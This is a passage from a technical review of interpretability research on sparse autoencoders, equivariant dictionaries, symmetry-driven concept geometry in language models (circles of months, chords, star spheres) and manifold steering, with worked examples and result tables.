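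The encoder has two layers because Erdogan and Lucic found that a linear one may fail to become invariant. With the four edge detectors, the only linear quantity that no rotation changes is their sum, so a linear latent that is invariant on every input can't distinguish the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) from (2, 2, 0, 0), while a nonlinear encoder can. But a more powerful encoder can also compute things that the network does not. A network might have four unconnected edge detectors and never use "edge at any angle" as a concept. The encoder could still learn to combine them, which would add a concept to the dictionary that came from the SAE rather than the network, and good reconstruction wouldn't reveal this.

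An equivariant SAE is much smaller than a group crosscoder. With 256-dimensional activations and 2,048 features, the decoder of an ordinary SAE has about 524,000 weights. A group crosscoder with Gorton's 32 transformations would have 16.8 million. An equivariant SAE would add only two 256-by-256 matrices to the ordinary decoder, for a total of about 655,000 weights.

A single matrix is also less flexible than separate blocks. Suppose again that the network has no detector for light at the right, and that the canonical version of an edge has the light at the right. The canonical activations are then all zero. No matrix can turn zeros into the responses of the other three detectors, so the tool loses the concept completely, though it could keep most of the concept with a different canonical version. A group crosscoder would do better because it has features for the other orientations and each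 block is fitted separately.

### Artificial features and simple shapes

Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated these activations in 16 dimensions from 8, 16, 18 or 32 features, each with an orbit of four versions, and later used orbits of 8, 16 and 32. They compared equivariant SAEs with ordinary SAEs, a group crosscoder and archetypal SAEs, which restrict what a feature can be to make training runs agree. They also trained wide versions of the ordinary and archetypal SAEs, with enough latents for each orientation to have its own. The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately than the baselines but recovered the true features better, with far fewer parameters than the wide SAEs or the crosscoder. Their advantage was especially clear when a probe had to detect a feature from a single latent.

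These tests used canonical versions fixed in advance. Erdogan and Lucic then repeated the experiment with orbits of four, choosing the canonical versions at random in each of five runs. The table shows the results for the SAE with a penalty on the latents. The match is the average cosine between true features and their partners in the dictionary. The F1 score combines the fraction of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the fraction of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs.

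| True features | Match with true directions | F1 from the best latent | F1 from the best four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 ± 0.066 | 0.636 ± 0.099 | 0.930 ± 0.051 |
| 16 | 0.878 ± 0.055 | 0.729 ± 0.119 | 0.842 ± 0.081 |
| 18 | 0.861 ± 0.051 | 0.678 ± 0.136 | 0.841 ± 0.072 |
| 32 | 0.771 ± 0.071 | 0.445 ± 0.094 | 0.630 ± 0.071 |

The scores were slightly lower and more variable than with fixed canonical versions. Erdogan and Lucic explain that features from randomly chosen orientations overlap more, which makes them harder to separate.

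These figures compare each run with the truth, and no experiment compares the runs with each other. If two dictionaries each match the truth with a cosine of 0.88 and their errors are unrelated, they match each other with a cosine of about 0.88², or 0.77. Two runs might also store the same concept in different orientations, so a fair consistency score would have to take the best match over all rotations, as Gorton's similarity does.

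The next test used real networks and simple pictures. Each picture had four quadrants with one of eight shapes in each, and the researchers rotated whole pictures by quarter turns. In a second set-up they also reflected them. They trained SAEs on two small networks that compress and reconstruct these pictures and on a vision transformer trained on other images. Then they asked 180 yes-or-no questions:

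- 8 about whether a shape is present
- 28 about a shape in a given orientation
- 32 about a shape in a given position
- 112 about a shape in a given orientation and position

To test whether a few latents were enough, they kept only the ones that differed most between the "yes" and "no" pictures, then trained probes on them. The table gives average F1 scores for probes on the reconstructions, with eight active latents per picture and 16 kept for the probe. "Equivariant" is the version with the basic loss.

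| Question | Group | Ordinary SAE | Wide SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | rotations | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.869 |
| Shape and orientation | rotations | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.891 |
| Shape and position | rotations | 0.629 | 0.609 | 0.665 |
| All three | rotations | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.736 |
| Shape | with reflections | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| Shape and orientation | with reflections | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.824 |
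| Shape and position | with reflections | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| All three | with reflections | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.597 |

Across all settings for sparsity and number of latents kept, one of the three equivariant versions scored best in 79 of 80 comparisons. The exception, shown in the table, was finding a shape's position when the pictures included reflections, where the wide SAE did best.

In the first experiments, an ordinary SAE with a two-layer encoder beat those with linear encoders, and with 32 active latents it matched the equivariant SAE. Erdogan and Lucic later gave every SAE a two-layer encoder, and the equivariant ones still came out ahead, so the encoder doesn't explain their lead. The data are very simple, though. Eight shapes in four places make only 4,096 different pictures before rotation, fewer than the 10,000 samples used for training.

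### Knowing how far the picture has turned

The largest gains are on questions about orientation, where the method is given information that the other SAEs aren't. It maps a canonical reconstruction back by applying Mᵖ, which requires knowing p. Erdogan and Lucic knew p because they had rotated the pictures themselves. Since all the shapes in a picture turn together, p also determines the orientation of every shape. The reconstruction therefore contains part of the answer, which an ordinary SAE has to extract from the activations.

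The scores fit this explanation. With reflections included, the equivariant SAE beats the ordinary one by 0.27 on questions that involve shape and orientation, but by only 0.02 on questions that involve shape alone. With rotations only, the equivariant SAE does better on shape and orientation than on shape alone, while the ordinary SAE does better on shape alone. Probes on the equivariant SAE's latents, which don't contain p, also do worse on questions that depend on rotation, as Erdogan and Lucic expected. The small gains on shape alone are better evidence that the features themselves have improved than the larger gains on shape and orientation.

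The design on which Erdogan and Lucic based theirs doesn't have this problem. Winter, Bertolini and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations*, trained an autoencoder for images and other data with an invariant code and a separate network that predicts the transformation. The decoder turns the code into a canonical version of the input, and the predicted transformation moves it back into place. An equivariant SAE could do something similar without another network by trying all four powers of M and keeping the one that best reproduces the activations:

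p̂ = the p that minimises ‖φ − MᵖD(E(φ))‖²

Repeating the orientation tests with p̂ would show how much of the gain depends on being given the answer. Another useful control would be to run an ordinary SAE on all four rotations of a picture and average its latents. This uses the same knowledge of the symmetry and also produces invariant latents, but the comparison on shapes doesn't include it.

### Galaxies and blood cells

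Erdogan and Lucic also tested two networks trained on scientific images. One had learned from a million photographs of galaxies and then from another 170,000, and the other from more than 380,000 pictures of single blood cells. They trained SAEs on the activations of each, then trained probes to sort the galaxies into four classes and the cells into 18. As with the artificial data, equivariant SAEs gave better probes than the other SAEs but often had worse reconstructions.

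All the labels in these two datasets are invariant. A spiral galaxy is still a spiral after a quarter turn, and a blood cell keeps its type. Orientation is irrelevant to these labels, and an SAE with invariant latents uses none of its few active latents to encode it. The better scores show that discarding orientation helps with such labels, but not whether the network itself discards it. Erdogan and Lucic also acknowledge that probes on the raw activations often do better than probes on any of the SAEs, so someone who only wants to classify galaxies has little reason to use an SAE, and an equivariant one has to be justified by its explanations.

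An SAE can have worse reconstructions and still give better probes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this with a simple linear autoencoder. If its features are perpendicular and of length 1, rotating them within the space they span changes every latent but leaves every reconstruction the same. A probe that uses all the latents does equally well before and after the rotation, but a probe limited to a few can do much worse afterward, because the rotation may spread a concept over many latents. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't measure how neatly an SAE separates concepts. Some of the error also comes from the fitted matrix M rather than the SAE, since M is inexact even when applied to the true canonical activations.

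Small differences in probing scores can be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six common tests of SAEs for language models. The most reliable, a form of sparse probing with 113 datasets, could distinguish very different SAEs. But when Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each, a different one scored highest for each seed on several measures, including some forms of sparse probing. In the setting of the table above, with rotations only, the three equivariant losses score 0.869, 0.868 and 0.872 for identifying which shape is present, which is too close to say that one is better.

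### A galaxy has no right way up

The shapes had a canonical orientation because the researchers drew them in one. A galaxy has none, so its canonical version is an arbitrary choice, such as the orientation in which the photograph is stored, and this can damage the reconstructions. Suppose that many galaxies look alike and that their stored photographs are spread evenly over four orientations, with activations (5, 0, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5). When the encoder receives one of these patterns, any of the four could be the canonical version it should reconstruct. The reconstruction with the smallest average squared error is their average, (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25), which keeps only the invariant part and misses 75% of the squared length. The damage would be smaller in the galaxy network that Erdogan and Lucic studied, since rotation changes its activations fairly little.

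A rule for choosing the orientation, such as turning the brightest arm to the top, would remove this ambiguity, but it would be a form of canonicalization and have the same abrupt jumps. If a galaxy turns slowly through 90 degrees and the rule may use only quarter turns, the canonical version can avoid jumping only by turning with the galaxy, which would leave it a quarter turn from where it started. But the galaxy at the end is a quarter-turned copy of the galaxy at the start, so the rule must give both the same canonical version. The canonical version must therefore jump somewhere during the turn.

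*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that for some symmetries, including rotations of two or more points in a plane, no continuous rule can choose a standard orientation for every input. For example, if we rotate each arrangement so that its first point lies to the right of the centre, the result jumps when that point passes through the centre. Near a jump, an SAE would have to learn very different targets for almost identical inputs. The paper's solution is to average over several orientations, with weights that depend on the input. For n points in a plane, n weighted orientations are enough to keep the result continuous. Nobody has yet built an SAE this way, and its target would be a blend of several orientations, which may be harder to interpret.

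Winter and colleagues let the decoder find its own canonical version during training, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one arbitrarily. But they note that the canonical version will change with the architecture or starting weights. In an interpretability tool, this would be another reason for two training runs to give different results.

### Larger groups and separate objects

Erdogan and Lucic tested real networks only with the four quarter turns and the eight transformations that include reflections, and they used larger orbits only in the artificial data. Powers of one matrix M could describe finer rotations, but any shrinkage would then build up over more steps. If M shortens some direction by 2% each time, 92% of the length remains after four steps and 52% after 32. They suggest requiring that applying M over a full turn give exactly the identity, which would rule out such shrinkage,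 but they have not tested this.

Rotations by any angle would need a continuous family of matrices, which could take the form exp(tA), where A is a single learned matrix and t is the angle. *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2023) already combines continuous transformations with sparse coding for pictures, learning patterns and their transformations together without labels. Those patterns and their transformed versions are both made of pixels, whereas an SAE would have to find the corresponding family in activations.

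A group that acts on the whole image also can't describe objects that turn separately. In the shapes data, a quarter turn rotates all four shapes and moves them to new quadrants, so M never has to represent one shape turning while the others stay still. Such changes are common between photographs. Shewmake and colleagues' model can describe them because it adds up the contributions of separate objects, so transforming one object's strengths changes only that object. An equivariant SAE applies one power of M to the entire reconstruction, so to describe them it would need a separate p for each object, or even for each active feature.

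## Where the circles and curves in language models come from

Researchers can rotate an image and measure how a network's activations change, but sentences have no comparable transformation. Language models still arrange some concepts in regular shapes. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that the activations for weekdays and months lie on circles, and other researchers have since found smooth curves for years and ages. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to a symmetry in how often words appear together.

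January and February appear near each other about as often as November and December do, after adjusting for how common each word is. If the same holds for all pairs of months that are equally far apart, you could move every name one place along the calendar without changing the table of adjusted pair counts. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The twelve possible shifts form a group, but they act on a family of related words rather than on whole inputs.

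### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models. These models learn one embedding for each word, using only which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. Their normalised co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

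Each entry of the matrix M compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. The entry is 0 if the two rates match and positive if the words appear together more often than chance. Earlier work showed that the models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue.

Under translation symmetry, each row of the months' part of M is the row above shifted by one place. The weight matrix that was equivariant under the quarter turn had the same pattern. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves, so month number m gets pairs of coordinates proportional to

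√λₖ · (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The pair with k = 1 places the months around a circle in calendar order, and the pair with k = 2 goes around twice a year. The eigenvalues λₖ follow from how co-occurrence changes with the interval between months.

### A year with four seasons

Suppose that each season has a normalised co-occurrence of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

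```
1.0  0.5  0.2  0.5
0.5  1.0  0.5  0.2
0.2  0.5  1.0  0.5
0.5  0.2  0.5  1.0
```

It has four eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- (0, 1, 0, −1), also with eigenvalue 0.8
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2

Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embeddings:

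| Season | Eigenvalue 2.2 | The pair with eigenvalue 0.8 | Eigenvalue 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.74 | (0.63, 0) | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0.74 | (0, 0.63) | −0.22 |
| Autumn | 0.74 | (−0.63, 0) | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0.74 | (0, −0.63) | −0.22 |

The equal pair spans a plane in which the seasons lie on a circle, a quarter turn apart. The first coordinate is the same for all four, so it disappears when you subtract the average. The last coordinate raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. The four edge detectors have the same irreducible blocks, since both examples have the symmetry C4.

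A small violation of the symmetry distorts the circle only slightly. If summer and winter had a co-occurrence of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the pair of eigenvalues would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the circle would become an ellipse about 13% narrower in one direction.

Symmetry determines which waves are possible, but the size of each one depends on the text, so symmetry alone doesn't make the circle the most prominent shape. If neighbouring seasons had a co-occurrence of 0.2 and opposite ones 0.5, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the circle only 0.5.

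### Months, years and maps in real models

In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so the slowest waves are the largest. The theory therefore predicts a circle in the two leading coordinates and a saddle when you add the third. Years aren't cyclic, so they should form an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. For the American states, the leading coordinates should vary slowly across the map.

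Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings made from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The shapes matched closely in their plots. The theory also predicted the waves' relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes. Some of the mismatches have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. "May" falls off the circle of months because it is also a common verb. In Gemma, it moves back towards the circle layer by layer if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The theory can't explain that correction, because a word embedding model gives each word the same embedding in every context.

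### Removing the months' own statistics

The circle of months does not come only from how often months appear with each other. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (with "May" left out when fitting the plane), and their inner products closely matched the deleted values.

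The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, the co-occurrence of any two depends only on the gap between their favourite times. The translation symmetry then follows from the model instead of being an assumption. The leading eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words. A thousand such words make a million entries in the table, of which the months account for just 144. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the largest patterns, so it restores the months to their places.

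In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This supports the explanation for word embeddings. Nobody retrained a language model on text without such sentences, so the test doesn't show that a language model would still form the circle.

### Chords and stars

Calendar shifts are only one kind of symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to any finite group G that can turn each word in a family into each other word in exactly one way. If co-occurrence stays the same when G acts on both words, so that M(gx, gy) = M(x, y), the embeddings consist of entries from the matrices of G's irreducible representations. After choosing one word as the starting point, you can label every other word by the element g that produces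 it. Its coordinates are then

√(λd/n) · ρ(g)ₐₛ

where ρ(g) is a d-by-d matrix from an irreducible representation, a and s pick out one of its entries, n is the number of words and λ is an eigenvalue set by the text. For the twelve calendar shifts, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines of the earlier result. On a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 when Storan and colleagues shuffled the names.

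The main new example from Storan and colleagues is the 24 major and minor chords. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval. Inversion reflects the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones, such as C major into F minor. Together these make a group of 24 transformations. Storan and colleagues counted how often chords appear close together in 371 chorales by Bach. They then averaged all the entries of M that the symmetry requires to be equal, which reduced 300 free numbers to 19. The averaged table still explained 82% of the variance. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that.

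The leading irreducible representation puts the major chords on one circle and the minor chords on another in the same plane. Each semitone step turns a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, forming the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with a cosine of 0.98.

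Algebra guarantees such a match once the counts are nearly symmetric, so a trained network is a more informative test. In ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, the cosine was 0.91. However, Storan and colleagues chose a layer where this pattern was strong and estimated the circles' size and offset from the same activations. The match shows that the predicted kind of shape fits ChordBERT, but they did not derive the exact shape from the Bach counts alone.

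With the chords, as with equivariant networks, building in the correct symmetry helped most when data were scarce. With only 12 chorales to learn from, the symmetric table predicted the embeddings of unseen chorales with a cosine similarity of 0.89, while the unconstrained table needed about 50 chorales to do as well. With half the collection, the unconstrained table was slightly better.

A version of the theorem for spheres applies to the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported in 2026 that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their real positions. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts that the embeddings consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The first three coordinates give an object's position on the sphere, the next five vary faster, and the seven after that vary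 faster still. In the language model Mistral Large 2, the cosine was 0.92 for the position coordinates and 0.73 for the next five, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when the objects were shuffled. Five of the seven models showed this ordering clearly, one was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B did not fit.

The evidence linking the sky sphere to text is weaker. The Wikipedia sample showed no relation between co-occurrence and angle. Storan and colleagues then tested 24 old astronomy books for the relation and selected the four that showed it, but the cosine was still only 0.55. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large model may well have been trained on that much, but this is a conjecture. Storan and colleagues also warn that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

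### Steering along the curves

Researchers who know a symmetry of the text can use it to predict a shape before examining the activations, then check whether the shape is there. This is a better basis for a prior than guessing a concept's geometry. But a shape inherited from word statistics could be present in a model without affecting its behavior, so an intervention is needed to show that it has an effect.

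In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions on layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For temperature, they gave the model sentences like "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different numbers, sorted the activations into a few ranges and averaged each range. They then moved the activations for one prompt from average to average in small steps. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" rose and fell smoothly along the way. Ages, years, colours and weekdays gave similar results. The paper also reports that SAEs split such shapes across many partly redundant features.

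These paths always led to a neighbouring average, so they don't show what happens if you leave the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), at layer 28 of the same model, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer, then moved between answers either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

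They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and measured how well distances between activations matched distances along the curve. The table gives the correlations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of the steering result is built into the method, since a curve drawn through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday ought to produce those answers at those points. A reverse test by Wurgaft and colleagues is less open to this objection. They searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural way, and found paths that followed the activation curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem with straight lines when a model's predictions followed a bell curve. Steering in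 a straight line towards a higher mean made the bell curve much too wide along the way, while steering along the curved path kept its width nearly constant.

### The sum that doesn't use the circle

These experiments show that later layers respond to an activation's position on the curve, but they do not show how the model calculated that position. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not start at August and turn halfway round the circle of months, as one might expect.

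The addition takes place around layer 18, at the last word of the prompt. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations there from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the opposite direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. A circle of twelve months can't produce this result, because 2 and 14 are the same point on it. At layer 18 the sum instead lies on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Directions found using ordinary addition also steered the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times larger than normal.

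The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout, but at the end of the prompt it becomes reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25. The search covered only the five leading components of the activations, so a fainter circle might exist in earlier layers. The circle's late appearance also explains why the steering worked at layer 28, where the model had already converted the sum to a month. A tool that assumed a twelve-month circle at every layer would correctly describe how the model represents the question and the answer but would miss the calculation in between.

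## Dictionary methods that assume a shape for concepts

Using an ordinary SAE doesn't avoid assumptions about shape, because its encoder already contains one. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show this by treating the encoder as a projection. The encoder first computes a list of scores v = Wx + b, one for each latent. It then replaces v with the nearest list in some allowed set S:

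f(x) = the list π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For a ReLU SAE, S contains every list without negative numbers, so the list in S nearest to v is v with its negative entries set to zero. For a TopK SAE, the lists in S must also have at most k nonzero entries. The choice of S limits each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which it is active. A latent can represent a single concept only if its receptive field can cover that concept's activations and exclude those of other concepts.

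### What each encoder can separate

A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts have activations near 1, 2 and 3 along the same line. One latent can isolate the first or the third but not the second, because any boundary leaves 2 on the same side as 1 or 3. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each input, so the latents' receptive fields divide the space by angle and can take more varied shapes. But k is the same for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

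Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both limits. It stores points wᵢ instead of directions and scores each one as −λ‖x − wᵢ‖², where x is the activation, so the points nearest x score highest. It then projects the scores onto the set of non-negative lists that sum to 1. With points at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, an activation of 2 gives the latents (0, 1, 0), and an activation of 2.25 gives (0, 0.75, 0.25). If the decoder stores the same points, it reconstructs the second activation as 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. Each latent responds only to its own neighbourhood, and the number of active latents can vary.

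Hindupur and colleagues tested the encoders on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, ReLU latents scored a perfect F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat cut could isolate, but never above 0.5 on one that a flat cut couldn't. TopK did moderately well on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. The second test used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

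SpaDE also had the most specific latents on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on the vision model DINOv2. All these tests used concepts that exclude each other, such as parts of speech, which favours SpaDE. Language models usually combine several concepts in one activation, and Bhalla and colleagues prove that stored points can't separate concepts combined this way. If an activation is the sum of a point on a month circle and a point on a temperature curve, a stored point near it represents a combination such as "January and freezing". Twelve months and ten temperatures would therefore need 120 points instead of 22. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while direction-based SAEs explained 84% to 96%.

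### When a dictionary captures a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues replace the linear representation hypothesis with a sum of concept manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, where mᵢ is a point on manifold i and only a few manifolds contribute to each x

If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual hypothesis. The number of features a dictionary needs to reconstruct a manifold depends on how many dimensions the manifold spans. One number specifies a position on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions, so reconstructing it takes two features.

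An SAE captures a manifold that spans k dimensions if a single group of at most k features reconstructs every point on it to within a small error ε. A dozen features that each cover one month don't capture the circle of months, even if together they reconstruct it well, because different points on the circle use different features.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from good reconstruction under two conditions. First, the dictionary must contain k features that span the manifold's subspace. Second, its coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its features, must satisfy

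μ < 1/(2k − 1)

For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so all features must be at least about 70.5 degrees apart. For a shape that spans four dimensions, they must be about 82 degrees apart. The condition applies to the whole dictionary, so an SAE violates it if it has split some other concept into several similar features.

The theorem also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing the latents, which can make them negative. A ReLU rules out negative values, so two perpendicular features reach only a quarter of their plane. Covering the whole plane takes at least three features, and some pair of them must have an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, which breaks the condition. A bias could shift the circle into the quarter that two features reach, but the SAE would add the same bias to inputs unrelated to the concept and need active latents to cancel it there.

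To see what training actually produces, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions. It has six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. Each example adds points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million examples, with k from 3 to 25, and found three regimes:

- **Shattering**, at low k: different features cover different parts of a manifold, and few of them are active together.
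- **Capture**, at intermediate k: a small group of features spans the manifold.
- **Dilution**, at high k: many overlapping features are active at each point, and no small group is enough.

Capture peaked near k = 4, but it can't have been complete there, because the four manifolds in an example span between ten and eleven dimensions on average, too many for four latents to describe. The benchmark is also probably less crowded than a language model, since all 48 manifolds together span about 126 dimensions, slightly fewer than the space has.

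### Finding the manifold from features that fire together

Even when no small group captures a manifold, its features can leave a pattern in which latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents once the others are known. Under capture, the latents of a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive. Under shattering, the couplings are negative because one latent's activity rules out another's. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. A standard algorithm then groups latents that have strong couplings of either sign. In the benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds most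 clearly for k between about 8 and 16, and decoding through these groups recovered all eight kinds of shape.

The same researchers trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Reconstructions of a manifold kept improving as they added features, even when the features far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold spans. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others marked the decade.

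They then compared ways of grouping the features, using the three most relevant to each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler statistic, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most cleanly. Cosine similarity between features failed, as it must under capture, because the two features that span a circle may be perpendicular. The test covered only nine features, but it suggests trying the simpler statistic first. A wider search without labels found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected group that tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

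### Grouped latents

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons why ordinary SAEs split concepts. The first is geometric. Suppose a concept fills d dimensions, its activations have length t, and the SAE can use only k < d features for it at a time. To keep the error below ε, the number of features it needs grows at least as fast as

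(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

Even if latents can be negative, a dictionary with one active feature at a time needs 16 directions to approximate every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius, and 158 to get within 1%. If two features can be active at once, two directions are enough to represent every point exactly.

The other reason is the sparsity penalty. Take the activation (1, 1) and features along the two axes. The latents are 1 and 1, and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. If the dictionary also has a feature along the diagonal, a single latent of √2, about 1.41, gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. The penalty therefore rewards extra features even when the dictionary already has the two it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for a penalty on the sum of the latents and note that their proof doesn't establish what TopK training does.

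Their alternative, SASA, divides the latents into groups and applies sparsity only to the groups. For each input, it keeps the s groups whose latents have the greatest combined length and sets the rest to zero. Latents within an active group can take any value, positive or negative. A separate penalty on the nuclear norm of the product of each group's encoder and decoder matrices discourages unnecessary dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, every optimal solution uses one group. They haven't extended the proof to activations that combine several concepts.

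SASA was compared with three ordinary kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small, all with the same number of features. SASA had 4,096 groups of six features, with 20 groups active at a time. Absorption occurs when a concept is present but its main latents stay inactive because other latents represent it instead.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance kept after replacing the activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
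| Full absorption, first letters of words | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, ten families such as weekdays and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| How well a written description predicts a unit's activity | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The family absorption score is biased towards SASA, because it treats each SASA group as one unit but scores the other SAEs one latent at a time. The first-letter test scores single latents for every method, and the member test allows every method up to six features, so SASA's improvements on those tests are better evidence. Reducing the groups from six latents to two raised family absorption to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE, while first-letter absorption stayed low.

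Removing the subspace of the group most specific to month names from Mistral 7B's activations lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. In prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from the subspace raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors gave at most 8.3%. These results show that the group affects whether the model names a month, but the experiments didn't test whether moving around the circle inside the group changes which month it names.

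SASA assumes that each concept fills a flat subspace no wider than a group. A wider concept will spread over several groups. A one-dimensional concept leaves room in its group for others, and the nuclear-norm penalty only partly prevents this. In a test on artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. Activations that form separate clusters instead of a continuous shape are a sign that a group holds several concepts. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so it looks more like four related concepts than one manifold. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applied similar methods to vision models and found that concepts typically had two to four dimensions, which suggests that groups of six or eight dimensions are often too wide.

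### Quadratic latents

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, build curvature into the latents themselves. Each latent multiplies two linear readings of the activations:

zᵢ = (lᵢᵀx)(rᵢᵀx)

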